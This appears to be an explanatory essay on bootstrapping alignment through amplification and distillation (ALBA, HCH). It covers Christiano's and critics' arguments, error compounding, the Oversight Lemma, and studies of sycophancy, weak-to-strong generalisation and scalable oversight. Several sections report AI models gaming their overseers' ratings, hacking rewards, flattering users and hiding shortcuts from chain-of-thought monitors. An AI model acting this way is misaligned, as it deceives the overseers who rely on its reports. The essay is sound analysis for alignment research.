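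A commenter thought that much depends on how long each person has. The commenter found it plausible that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. But the commenter thought ten million scientists with ten minutes each could not match one scientist with a week, unless they became "human transistors" in a machine that none of them understood. Each scientist has to catch up on the earlier work before adding anything. If that takes two days, a scientist with a week still has five days for new work, but one with ten minutes can't even finish catching up.

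Another commenter worried that even a week might not be enough for creative scientific work, because results, failed attempts and judgments about what to try next would accumulate until each scientist spent the whole week reading about them. Christiano hoped to avoid this by spreading the knowledge over many people so that nobody had to absorb it all, but he called it an open question whether this would work. He hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two that people could learn to break up such tasks. Two years later, he acknowledged that these had not appeared and that progress on easier physics questions was much slower than he had hoped.

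Flashes of insight may be even harder to split up. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* recounts how the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan solved a puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. The goal is to find the length of the street and the house for which the numbers to its left add up to the same total as those to its right. A team that knew only arithmetic could try every length and find that the street has 288 houses and the answer is number 204. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction (fractions nested inside fractions) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. Mathematicians have since verified most of his results by explicit reasoning, but the post expresses doubt that such reasoning could reproduce the intuitions behind them.

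Christiano suggested that a brute-force search could replace a flash of insight if the group could reliably judge the candidates. But the search would have to include the right kind of candidate, and a team that tried one street after another might not think of a continued fraction. A commenter on the Ramanujan post proposed that HCH could instead work out how an AI with such intuitions reasons, then reason the same way, but warned that this might require new theory and an enormous amount of work.

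Hubinger points out that if the most valuable tasks need insights that a tree of people cannot reproduce, the resulting agent will not be able to compete with other advanced AI. But the tree only needs to work with the kind of people whose answers the model learns from, and they could have a lot of practice at breaking problems into parts.

### The case against splitting problems up

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks ordinary workplaces show that people are bad at splitting up problems. He compares HCH to a bureaucracy of infinite size. In his view, real bureaucracies fail mainly because it is hard to divide a new problem into parts that people can work on separately, rather than because people pursue their own interests. He thinks most people in them are honestly trying to help.

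One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. She doesn't know the law, and her lawyer doesn't know exactly what she wants. Wentworth expects a business owner who is also an expert in contract law to produce a much better contract than the two of them together, even though people have had centuries to solve this problem and strong financial reasons to do so.

Someone with experience of engineering teams agreed with him. On a team of ten, everyone had to keep explaining their work to everyone else, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm. A hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time could not have replaced the team.

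Wentworth accepts that some problems split well, and gives production lines and competitive markets as examples. But bootstrapping relies on splitting problems repeatedly, and a single part that people cannot split may spoil the whole solution.

Shah thought B would have advantages that a human organisation lacks. Copies of one agent have less reason for office politics. They can also use a much more elaborate system for working together, because the builders need to teach it to only one model, while an organisation has to teach every employee. Wentworth found the point about teaching persuasive. Shah also argued that B could be far larger than any organisation. If each agent asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰. Wentworth did not see why this would help, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

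Wei Dai questioned the comparison with human organisations on other grounds. Economists' models of why organisations are inefficient usually assume that people have different interests, and most of the inefficiency disappears without that assumption. Wentworth replied that people who share a goal still have to find out the downsides of each other's choices. A commenter supported him with the example of housemates who trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, until they agreed that each of them would pay for any risk of infection they brought home.

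Dai answered that such costs may not be a serious problem for HCH, which has an infinite supply of free labour. That is a reasonable defence of HCH as a theoretical limit, but a weaker defence of an actual B, whose builders have to pay for every copy.

Wentworth and Shah disagree less about small teams. Both correctly predicted that people who passed a problem along in shifts of a few minutes would struggle. Shah expects a group of copies of himself to do much better than he could alone if they have time to learn to work together. Wentworth also thinks a small team of his copies would do far better than he does, though mainly by keeping the number of copies low. His objection therefore counts much more against amplifying an agent without limit than against the first step from A to B.

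## Whether a system made of aligned parts is itself aligned

Suppose copies of A can divide up a hard problem and solve it together. Even if every copy is trying to help the user, their combined answer may not help her. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in his 2018 challenge to Christiano. He thought it obvious that a whole can lack a property that all its parts have, and asked what further assumption would make B aligned.

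Yudkowsky adapted an example that the philosopher John Searle used to argue that following rules is not understanding. A person who speaks only English sits in a room and sends out fluent replies in Chinese by following a book of rules for handling Chinese symbols. Yudkowsky asked what the person can influence. If the room orders dinner, the person can't make it order a dish they like, because they don't know which symbols refer to food.

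Yudkowsky called a team of people who never see the whole problem a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". His objection amounts to a dilemma:

- If every copy understands what its work is for, its good intentions can shape the result. But B can then use only ideas that a copy of A can grasp in the time it has, so B may not be much stronger than A.
- If the copies don't understand, B may be much stronger. But they may be running a powerful program whose aims none of them can see.

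In support of the first half, Yudkowsky imagined a neural network that chooses slightly better Go moves the longer it runs. Somebody trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, runs the second network for longer, and repeats this. If the original network stops improving, the procedure stops improving there too, because it has no outside signal of whether its moves are good. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't regard this as a serious limit, since he expected that even people who each had little time would eventually reach good enough answers.

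Letting the people in the room break the rules when they think it's morally right doesn't help, because they don't know what the symbols mean and so can't tell when to intervene. Yudkowsky's worst case is a team that unknowingly carries out a search for whatever its members will approve of most. If the search is much more capable than they are, he expects it to find answers that win their approval by exploiting their weaknesses.

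### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepted that aligned parts can make up an unaligned whole. In his argument for B, he instead assumes that misalignment comes from "specific optimization pressures in the system". He wants to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing any harmful optimisation, and repeat. If both conditions hold in every round, none of the resulting agents will contain harmful optimisation.

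The second condition is easy to break by accident. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano describes a team in which one copy asks, "What does the user want?" It receives a description of the user's values and passes on the question of which behaviour is best according to those values. The description is bound to be incomplete, and the behaviour that best satisfies it may include preventing the user from changing it, even though both questions sound harmless. The group of helpful agents then pursues a fixed measure, much as Armstrong's chain did.

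Christiano later suggested a safer second question, which asks what the team should do given that this is the best guess about the user's values. A copy asked this can answer that the team should check with the user first. Wei Dai and another experienced reader had both missed the distinction in the original example. Christiano replied that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to keep such a system corrigible. He had already written that being sensible would not be enough, and that the people involved would need to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble.

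So each side's argument depends on a premise that the other doubts. Yudkowsky's holds only if the most valuable work requires computations that no copy can follow, and some of these computations will have aims of their own. Christiano's holds only if the work can be divided into steps whose purpose a copy can judge without understanding the whole. An auditor who has never run an airline can still notice a payment to a director's cousin, but might not notice that a new pricing formula is meant to hide the airline's losses.

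Christiano thought the disagreement was really about whether people can split up intellectual work, and he hoped to settle it with simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. Such tests would need to measure safety as well as success. For example, researchers could ask a team to build something that no member understands in full. The researchers would plant a step in it that benefits somebody other than the user, then see whether members who each review one part find that step. The results would favour Yudkowsky if members found it much less often as the tasks got harder, and Christiano if they kept finding it. If the team couldn't build the thing at all, that would be evidence for the first half of the dilemma.

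### How errors multiply

B can also go wrong without any hidden program, simply because it calls A so often. If A fails once in 1,000 calls, and any failure ruins an answer that takes 200 calls, the probability that B fails is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

B fails about 18% of the time, roughly 180 times as often as A. More rounds raise the failure rate. If A² learns to reproduce B¹'s decisions, including the failures, and B² makes 200 calls to A², an answer from B² is as likely to fail as one that depends on 40,000 calls to A¹.

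| Rounds of amplification | Calls behind each answer | Failure rate if A¹ fails once in 1,000 calls | Failure rate if A¹ fails once in 1,000,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 200 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 40,000 | almost 100% | 4% |
| 3 | 8,000,000 | almost 100% | 99.97% |

In practice, other copies will catch some of the failures. If the copy that receives a wrong hotel price notices it nine times out of ten, the 18% falls to 2%. But a copy that has turned against the user can try to make its contribution look right, and the others may catch this far less often.

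B can also make every call three times and use the answer that at least two copies give. If failures are independent, two or more of the three copies fail about 3 times in a million, which cuts B's failure rate from 18% to 0.06% for three times the computation. But if one in ten of A's failures comes from a question that every copy gets wrong, B's failure rate stays at about 2% no matter how many copies it uses.

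A flaw that all the copies share can spread up the ALBA hierarchy without any of them noticing. Suppose A¹ avoids telling a client that she can't afford something she is excited about. B¹ asks several copies of A¹ whether she should buy a boat, and they all encourage her. When B¹ trains A², it rewards encouragement and penalizes honest warnings, so A² learns the same flaw. A², being more capable, also finds better reasons to buy the boat. No copy in B² would then object, so the flaw goes unnoticed unless a person is still part of the system and checks her bank balance.

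### Reliability amplification

Christiano proposed reliability amplification to repair occasional failures, and a separate method for inputs that make every copy fail. Reliability amplification starts with an agent that is well-meaning with probability 1 − ε and hostile with a small probability ε, and is meant to produce a group that is much less likely to act badly.

His method starts with three copies, which discuss the decision and each propose an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. Two hostile copies would defeat this, but with ε at 1 in 1,000, only about 3 groups in a million would have two. About 3 groups in 1,000 would have a single hostile copy.

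If the two good copies can't tell a bad proposal from a good one, the group chooses the bad one a third of the time and fails 1 time in 1,000, as often as a single copy. If they let a bad proposal through only 1 time in 30, the group fails about 1 time in 10,000, and B's failure rate over 200 calls falls from 18% to about 2%. Using three such groups in place of three copies could cut it to about 0.2%, if the groups are as good as the copies at recognising a bad proposal. The method only helps if good copies are better than chance at recognising good actions.

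A long series of decisions is harder to protect. Suppose three copies are planning a client's move to another country, and each has a different plan. The group adopts the first step of one plan, but only the copy that wrote that plan knows how to continue it. If that copy later fails, the other two can't take over. Christiano proposes that the copies work out a shared plan that any of them could continue, but this takes time they could have spent on the move itself.

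The copies also have to be about equally capable. Two well-meaning people are unlikely to outvote a hostile superintelligence, because it can win them over during the discussion.

Reliability amplification therefore costs some capability, while ordinary amplification costs some reliability. Christiano gave a condition for the two together to make progress. Let ordinary amplification add Δ′ to capability and multiply the failure rate by R′, and let reliability amplification subtract Δ from capability and divide the failure rate by R. Then the builders can gain capability without losing reliability if

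Δ′ ÷ log R′ > Δ ÷ log R

Suppose ordinary amplification adds 10 points and makes failures 200 times as common, while each round of reliability amplification makes them a tenth as common. The builders need an average of 2.3 rounds of reliability amplification to bring failures back to their original rate. If each round subtracts 3 points, the net gain is about 3 points. If each subtracts 5, they lose more than they gained. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that real systems would satisfy the condition.

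The builders need less of this repair if B trains its successor by scoring actions instead of demonstrating them. If scores run from 0 to 1 and B fails 1% of the time, its failures change an action's average score by at most 0.01. A terrible action will still score badly on average, so a successor that learns from the scores should avoid it. This protects only against occasional failures, because if B always misjudges a certain kind of action, it will always give that kind the wrong score.

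### Security amplification

Security amplification is the repair for inputs that defeat every copy. It starts with an agent that the right message can turn against its user, and tries to produce a group that is much harder to turn. Christiano measures an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly. He wants each round to multiply that difficulty, because adding a fixed amount each time would take far too many rounds.

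His method is to split inputs into pieces, as in the example of the copies that each read one word. To explain why this should help, he imagines a person generating questions at random, and defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability of generating Q. A question that comes up once in 2⁴⁰ attempts has a complexity of 40 bits. Half of the time, the person generates a question by first thinking of a bigger one and then picking one of the N smaller questions that arise in answering it. A piece that could have come from many bigger questions is therefore more likely to turn up than any one of them, and so is simpler. "When did this happen?" might be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or about the effects of the Spanish flu.

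With N = 16, a piece that could have come from any of 1,024 questions of 40 bits has a complexity of at most 35 bits. A piece that could have come from only one question is not guaranteed to be simpler than that question. The guarantee therefore depends on the pieces revealing little about the question they came from. An attack on the group then has to survive being broken into simpler and simpler pieces. On this measure, the 100 million random questions in which Christiano expected to find no attack correspond to about 27 bits. He would have felt unsafe relying on 10³⁰ questions, or about 100 bits. He was sure his definition of complexity was not the right one and expected somebody to improve on it.

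The loss of capability is much clearer than the gain in security. The agent gets worse at translating French with each round, until it may know no French and can only recommend a dictionary. Christiano describes the result as an impoverished overseer that can answer only the billion most common questions. The copies might relearn the lost skills from an expert or a dictionary, but each of these is another input that might mislead them.

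In 2018 Christiano offered money for criticism of his approach, and *Prize for probable problems* lists two awards that bear on this repair. Wei Dai received $5,000 for a discussion of whether an agent can learn corrigibility in small pieces. Dai suspected that people can apply their knowledge of how to be helpful only to whole requests, as with their knowledge of French. A team that sees only fragments would then take instructions too literally and miss what the user meant. If Dai is right, pieces small enough to protect the team from attack would also deprive it of the judgment that made A worth copying.

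In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make some money. The AI doesn't know that hacking into a bank is against the user's morals, so it does this without being noticed. Christiano classed this as a failure of competence. He would call the AI incorrigible only if it had hidden the hack to avoid correction, and he expected a corrigible AI to recover from mistakes of this size. But an AI that is corrigible in this sense can still serve its user badly by misunderstanding what she wants. For B to serve her better than A does, it has to understand her requests at least as well as A does.

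The other award, of $3,000, went to a commenter called eric_langlois. Systems made of simple parts can often run any program. Hackers exploit this by stringing together harmless fragments of a program's own code to make it do something its writers never intended. An attacker might likewise find an input that leads the team to carry out a harmful program, even though no copy sees anything alarming. Langlois credited another reader with pointing out that copies with a narrow view may be less able to notice the attack. Splitting up inputs could therefore protect each copy but leave the team more exposed, which is the second half of Yudkowsky's dilemma.

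### Whether HCH would be aligned

These problems may not come only from imperfect models, and even a perfect version of the scheme might be unsafe. That perfect version is HCH, the endless tree of people. Hubinger notes that training a model to imitate its own amplification is only as safe as HCH, and he thinks HCH's safety depends heavily on who the people are and how they work. Since the builders control what the people do, he hopes the builders can ensure that all the optimisation comes from the people and none from "memetic selection".

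Memetic selection is competition between messages to be passed on. John Wentworth describes somebody far down the tree who ignores the assigned question and reports that whoever asked the original question urgently needs to know something else. If the report is gripping enough, the next person up passes it on, and so does the one after that. Suppose each person receives ten messages and passes on the most compelling. After seven levels, the message that reaches the top has been selected from ten million. People may have chosen it because it is true or because they found it hard to ignore, and this selection can happen even if nobody has bad intentions.

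Christiano also lists this among the ways a group of corrigible agents can go wrong. He thought reliability and security amplification could probably fix it, because both work on groups as well as on individuals, but he found the subject confusing and said researchers lacked the tools to analyse it. One commenter suggested that HCH is especially vulnerable because its members mostly exchange arguments and seldom check them against the world. On that view, giving each person a laboratory would help.

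Another critic thought that HCH might settle into patterns that reproduce themselves, as when very sad messages make people write very sad replies. The most stable patterns would correct small deviations, and would probably look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human behaviour. Every position in the tree holds a copy of the same person, so all of them are susceptible to the same patterns.

A defender of HCH answered that if careful people who think for long enough are bound to reach strange conclusions, then people who work on alignment without HCH will reach them too. The critic replied that a person remembers far more from one day to the next than the people in HCH can put in a message, and that ordinary research involves many kinds of people. The defender proposed to fill the tree with a community of researchers and give them longer to work. These changes strengthen the comparison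 by making HCH more like ordinary research, but they also make HCH harder for a model to learn to imitate.

HCH could also fail its user because the people in it have strong principles. If the user asked for help with something these people consider monstrous, they might mislead the user, especially if there were no time for honest persuasion. A hierarchy of good people does its assigned task only if good people would choose to do it. Builders who want B to keep its user in control would therefore have to choose people who put the user's control ahead of their own moral views, or instruct them to do so.

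Language models now exchange messages with one another, so harmful ideas could spread among them even without a tree of people. According to Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, developers who check a model's alignment only at the end of training may miss this, because the misalignment can arise well after deployment. So in bootstrapping, an A that passes every test on its own may still change once its copies begin to talk to one another.

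### Models that learn from their own judgments

Experiments have shown how a model's own judgments can strengthen one of its flaws. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studied methods that train a model to agree with itself. In one, the model drafts an answer, reviews it, writes an improved version and trains on that version. This is a miniature ALBA loop, with the review as amplification and the training as distillation. In another, the model writes three answers and trains on the one it assigns the highest probability.

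Africa and Mani trained open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four flaws. They then applied one of seven such methods and measured whether the flaw had grown or shrunk. One flaw was sycophancy, which they tested with questions such as whether 8 is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18. The correct answer is 6, but a sycophantic model agrees with the user that it is 8.

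The study included 602 runs. Training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of the relevant runs. It reduced "emergent misalignment", a broad tendency to misbehave that models pick up from narrow training on bad advice, in 72% of runs. It reduced reward hacking, or gaming a test instead of doing the task, in 63%. Reliance on accidental patterns in the training data fell in half of the runs, as would be expected by chance.

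Africa and Mani suggest that the difference comes from how stable a flaw is. Sycophantic answers nearly all followed the same template of agreement and praise, whereas models hacked rewards in many different ways. In their comparison, a small model's answers differed from a large model's about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. Agreement between models may therefore cancel out scattered flaws and reinforce shared ones, as voting does with errors.

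A control experiment supports only half of that conclusion. Models trained on a single answer of their own, with no choosing or revising, also hacked rewards less often, so agreement can't be the main reason for the improvement. But their sycophancy fell by only 0.7 percentage points, while the draft-and-review method raised it by 7.8. The harm therefore seems to come from the step in which the model judges or revises its own work. Sycophancy also rose when a separate reward model, rather than the model itself, chose the answers.

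On average, the training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in a base model, which had learned only to predict text, but barely changed it in versions that had also learned from human feedback. Two of the methods train a model to answer a leading question as it would answer a neutral one. These methods had worked in earlier research on models that mostly answered neutral questions honestly. But the models that Africa and Mani had made sycophantic often flattered the user even when answering neutral questions, so the methods taught them to flatter more.

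Africa and Mani created these flaws on purpose, and flaws that arise naturally may behave differently. They did not test models that scheme, but they expect scheming to be a coherent flaw, like sycophancy.

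## Passing the improvement on to a new model

Training a model on an AI's judgments can strengthen its flaws, as the experiments on sycophancy showed, but bootstrapping requires it. B is too slow to use as the building block for another round, so someone has to train a fast successor to decide roughly as B would.

The successor will probably be less able than B, which is acceptable if it is still better than A. Suppose A scores 50 on a test of how well it serves its user, and B scores 70. A successor that scores 60 keeps half of the gain, and the next round can start from there. One that scores 45 is worse than A, even though the amplification worked. A loss of alignment is harder to spot than a loss of ability, because a successor might also score 60 by learning what pleases B.

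### The Oversight Lemma

Christiano's reason for expecting alignment to survive the training is the Oversight Lemma. It states that if B is aligned and more capable than the successor, a successor that learns to earn B's approval will be aligned at its own capacity. The argument has four steps:

1. B is aligned, so it gives higher ratings to actions that it believes serve the user better.
2. The successor has learned to earn high ratings, so it picks the action that it expects B to rate highest.
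3. B is more capable than the successor, so B can see any flaw in an action that the successor can see.
4. The action that B rates highest is therefore at least as good for the user as the one that a well-meaning agent of the successor's capacity would have picked.

These steps don't require the successor to care about the user. An agent that optimizes only for high ratings would make the same choices as a helpful one, as long as B's ratings are right.

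The third step explains why Christiano advised builders to raise capacity very slowly. Builders choose each successor's size and training time, so they can keep it much less capable than its overseer. But Christiano writes in the ALBA post that it is not enough for the overseer to be more capable. B can be smarter than the successor overall and still not know something the successor has found out.

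Suppose a client wants to rent a flat. The successor reads 200 listings and everything published about each street, and discovers that a nightclub will soon open below one of the flats. B thinks more carefully than the successor, but it sees only the listing for the flat that the successor proposes, which doesn't mention the nightclub.

| Flat | B's rating | B's rating if it knew what the successor knows |
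|---|---|---|
| Above the future nightclub | 9 | 2 |
| On a quiet street | 8 | 8 |

A well-meaning agent would propose the quiet flat. The successor proposes the other one, because B will rate it higher.

Searching through many options makes this much more common than B's accuracy would suggest. Suppose B overrates only one flat in 100, but by enough to put that flat at the top of any list. If testers show B flats at random, they will find that it is right 99% of the time. Among 200 flats, however, the probability that B overrates at least one is

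1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The successor will propose an overrated flat in 87% of its searches. It can do this without detecting what is wrong with the flat, as long as it can predict the rating.

### Letting the overseer see the reasoning

Christiano used the term "informed oversight" for the problem of giving B the knowledge it lacks. The usual proposal is to let B see how the successor reached its answer as well as the answer itself. B might read the successor's written reasoning, ask it questions or inspect the activity inside its neural network. If the successor's reasoning mentions the nightclub, B can lower its rating from 9 to 2, and the quiet flat becomes the successor's best choice. B only has to understand why the nightclub matters and doesn't have to discover it.

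The successor's written reasoning may leave out information B needs to judge its work. Suppose the user asks for an original short story, and the successor reproduces one from an obscure book. Even if B is an excellent critic, it may praise the story because it has never read the book. A language model can recite a passage from memory without writing down where it came from, so B would have to look inside the network to find out that the story was copied.

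Another problem with using the reasoning for training is that it favours leaving out the nightclub. Once B's ratings depend on what the successor writes, the successor can avoid the rating of 2 by proposing the quiet flat, which B rates 8, or by proposing the flat above the nightclub without mentioning the nightclub, which B rates 9.

Google did something like this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning. The model did not mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took at the start of the run, and this rose to 36.4% by the end.

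*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms connected with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. Anyone who judged by the reasoning alone would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number it took without mentioning them in its reasoning roughly quadrupled.

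This run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released. But in a comparable Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. So the penalty is probably why the model in the first run stopped mentioning them.

The result was not a surprise, because OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already described experiments in which penalising a model's "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on written reasoning. The same kind of accident has also happened more than once at Anthropic, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the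 usual name for written reasoning.) Redwood Research warns that if developers use an affected model's reasoning to begin training later models, those models could inherit some of its tendency to hide its intentions. In a bootstrapping chain, one such mistake could make every later model harder to oversee.

If B's builders keep the reasoning out of B's ratings, B will go on overrating the flat above the nightclub, but if they include it, the reasoning may stop being informative.

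A compromise is to let B read the reasoning in a sample of cases that it does not rate. When B learns about the nightclub, it can look up planned building work for every flat it rates afterwards. Flats above future nightclubs will then get low ratings whether or not the successor mentions the problem. Google's policy is similar. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google as saying that it uses warnings from its monitors to fix weaknesses in its training environments but avoids using them as a training signal.

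The compromise may only slow the damage. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* trained models in toy environments and penalised them only for what their final answers contained. When the penalty targeted answers that admitted to a form of cheating, the admission disappeared from the reasoning too. In thezvi's summary of Google's tests, Gemini 4 Argon could also often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it had a motive to, but it did worse on hard tasks when it did so. If that continues to hold, B will learn most from the reasoning on tasks that the successor finds difficult, and should trust that reasoning less on easy ones.

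### How many steps to take

An overseer should find it easier to handle a slightly stronger model than a much stronger one, but raising capacity in smaller steps takes more steps, and each can fail. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) developed a mathematical theory of this trade-off in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. In the process they call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger model that is not yet trusted. If that goes well, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next one.

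In the theory, each step is a game between a Guard, which is the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Both have Elo scores, a kind of rating that chess players use. If E_G is the Guard's score and E_H is Houdini's, the probability that the Guard wins is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) ÷ 400))

With equal scores, the Guard wins half the time. A Guard that is 400 points ahead wins about 91% of games, and one that is 400 points behind wins about 9%.

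Every model also has a general Elo score, which measures its overall ability. Skill at a particular game stays flat until general ability is high enough for the model to play at all, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off when there is nothing more to gain. The slope of the linear part is the skill points gained per point of general ability, and it can differ between Guards and Houdinis.

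Oversight succeeds only if the Guard wins at every step, so the theory multiplies the probabilities for all n steps:

P(n) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If both slopes are 1, and the last Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability but only equal to it at the game, then a Guard would lead by 400 points in the game against a Houdini of the same general ability. With n equal steps, each Houdini is 400 ÷ n points above its Guard in general ability, which reduces the Guard's lead in the game to 400 − 400 ÷ n.

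| Steps | Guard's lead in each game | Chance of winning each game | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 360 | 89% | 31% |
| 20 | 380 | 90% | 12% |

Two steps are better than one because the Guard's chance of winning each game rises so much. Beyond two steps, that chance improves very little and can never exceed 91%. But each new step adds another game that the Guard has to win, so its chance of winning them all falls towards zero as steps are added.

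The best number of steps depends on the game. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is best when both slopes are 1 and a Guard and a Houdini of the same general ability are evenly matched. When the Guard has a very large advantage, the best step size stays at about 174 points of general ability. Between these extremes, dividing the work into several steps sometimes raises the chance of success from under 5% to over 95%.

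So the theory supports gradual growth up to a point, whereas ALBA recommends growth that is as slow as practical. They differ mostly in what they assume about very small steps. ALBA assumes that an overseer will almost never fail if the successor is only slightly more capable than the last one. If halving a step divides its risk by four, and a single large step fails 40% of the time, then at least one of two steps with a 10% risk each fails 19% of the time, and at least one of four steps with a 2.5% risk each fails about 10% of the time, so smaller steps are always better. In the Elo theory, the risk in the example never falls below 9% per step, because a Guard sometimes loses even to a Houdini that is no more capable than itself.

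ALBA also has B do the overseeing, whereas the theory gives the Guard no extra help from amplification. If amplification added 800 points to every Guard in the example, the chance of success would be about 99% with one to four steps and 98% with twenty. Very slow growth would then do little harm, but it wouldn't help.

Finally, the theory treats the steps as independent and assumes that nobody can repair a failure. If all the Guards had the same blind spot, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and a chain of twenty steps that each succeed 90% of the time might succeed nearly 90% of the time overall, instead of 12%. But dependence could also make the chain less reliable, since a Guard slightly corrupted by an earlier failure may be less able or less willing to stop the next Houdini. As for repair, Christiano expects corrigible agents to fix some of the errors they inherit.

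Engels and colleagues measured the scores of real language models in four games:

- In Mafia, a party game, the villagers try to identify a secret enemy among them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a fault that another model has deliberately hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from an imaginary company.

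They then used the theory to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and they were lower for larger gaps. Even the Debate result is poor, because a judge tossing a coin would be right half the time.

These figures are rough. The researchers tested only single steps and calculated the rest, and they used ordinary models told to play Houdini in games much simpler than real oversight. The comparison between games is probably more reliable than the percentages. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better Guards but hardly any better Houdinis, so oversight became easier as both sides improved. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the Houdinis more. People who build a bootstrapping chain can partly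 choose how their overseers do the checking, and they should look for methods in which, as in Debate, extra ability helps the overseer more than the model it oversees.

### When a student outdoes its teacher

The Oversight Lemma requires an overseer that is more capable than the successor. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation studies cases without one, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that the student often did better than its teacher. For example, GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2 on a range of language tests after training on GPT-2's labels. Those models are now far out of date. The experiment did not establish why the students did better, but Burns and colleagues suspected that the labels drew out knowledge the student already had.

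Suppose a weak model sorts a client's emails into urgent and not urgent, and is right 80% of the time. A strong model is then trained on these labels, and it can already tell fairly well which emails are urgent. If the weak model's mistakes are scattered, no simple rule predicts them, so the strong model fits the labels best by sorting emails by their actual urgency, and it can end up right nearly all the time. But if the mistakes all come from marking every message from the client's boss as urgent, the rule "urgent, or from the boss" fits every label. The strong model may well learn that rule and repeat the mistake.

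Theorists have since worked out conditions under which the student wins. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the role of pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text. In their simplified model, the correct answer to a task corresponds to a direction in a space with very many dimensions, and the student has to turn towards it. A student that starts from a random direction makes no progress on a hard task, even with correct labels, because noise drowns out the signal. Pre-training can solve this by starting the student close enough to the right direction. If the teacher's bias is also small enough, and the training steps are small enough to be stable, the student's average squared distance from the truth after a given amount of training is, apart from an error that vanishes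 in very large spaces, at most

c × D₀ + (1 − c) × D∞, where D∞ = 7δG ÷ μ + 2φ² ÷ μ²

D₀ is the initial limit on the distance. The number c begins at 1 and shrinks with training, so the limit moves from D₀ towards the floor D∞. The first part of the floor comes from training noise, which depends on the step size δ and the size G of random fluctuations. The second part comes from the teacher's bias φ, and doubling that bias quadruples this part. μ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the truth. The student is sure to beat its teacher only if the teacher is further from the truth than the limit.

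Yao and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in language models. They took 154 snapshots of Pythia and 317 of OLMo, models with about 7 billion parameters each, from different points in pre-training. Using labels from a model with about 1 billion parameters, they trained each snapshot to judge which answers were helpful or harmless. The earliest snapshots failed to beat their teachers. Later ones succeeded, but their accuracy levelled off short of perfect, as the theory predicts. Students were also more likely to beat their teachers when a simple linear classifier could easily read the relevant concept from their internal activity. This was a better guide to success than the usual measure of progress in pre-training, so builders might be able to use it to check whether a successor is ready to learn from a weaker overseer.

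In simulations by Yao and colleagues, a student that trained for too long slipped back towards its teacher's level because it began to learn the teacher's mistakes. Earlier experiments with language models had found the same.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, modelled a student whose pre-training has narrowed the relevant feature down to a small part of a large space but has not identified it. They proved that a weak teacher's labels let the student find the feature with about s^(3/2) examples, where s is the number of dimensions in the small part, however large the whole space is. If the small part has 100 dimensions and the whole space has 10,000, the student needs around 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. A learner without this head start would need at least around 10,000.

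This theory guarantees only that the student's error on the task itself will be about the same size as the teacher's, which is less than the 2023 experiment might suggest. The student's advantage is that it also keeps its other skills, whereas ordinary fine-tuning made the same student forget tasks that resembled the new one. Awano and Suzuki tested their results only on artificial data.

Both theories help explain what B can and cannot pass on. A successor can learn from B's judgments which of the things it already knows are relevant, but it can also learn B's systematic mistakes. If B never considers future nightclubs, "what B would rate highly" fits B's ratings better than "what is good for the client", and a capable successor may understand both ideas. Weak-to-strong generalisation is therefore least reliable where the Oversight Lemma also fails.

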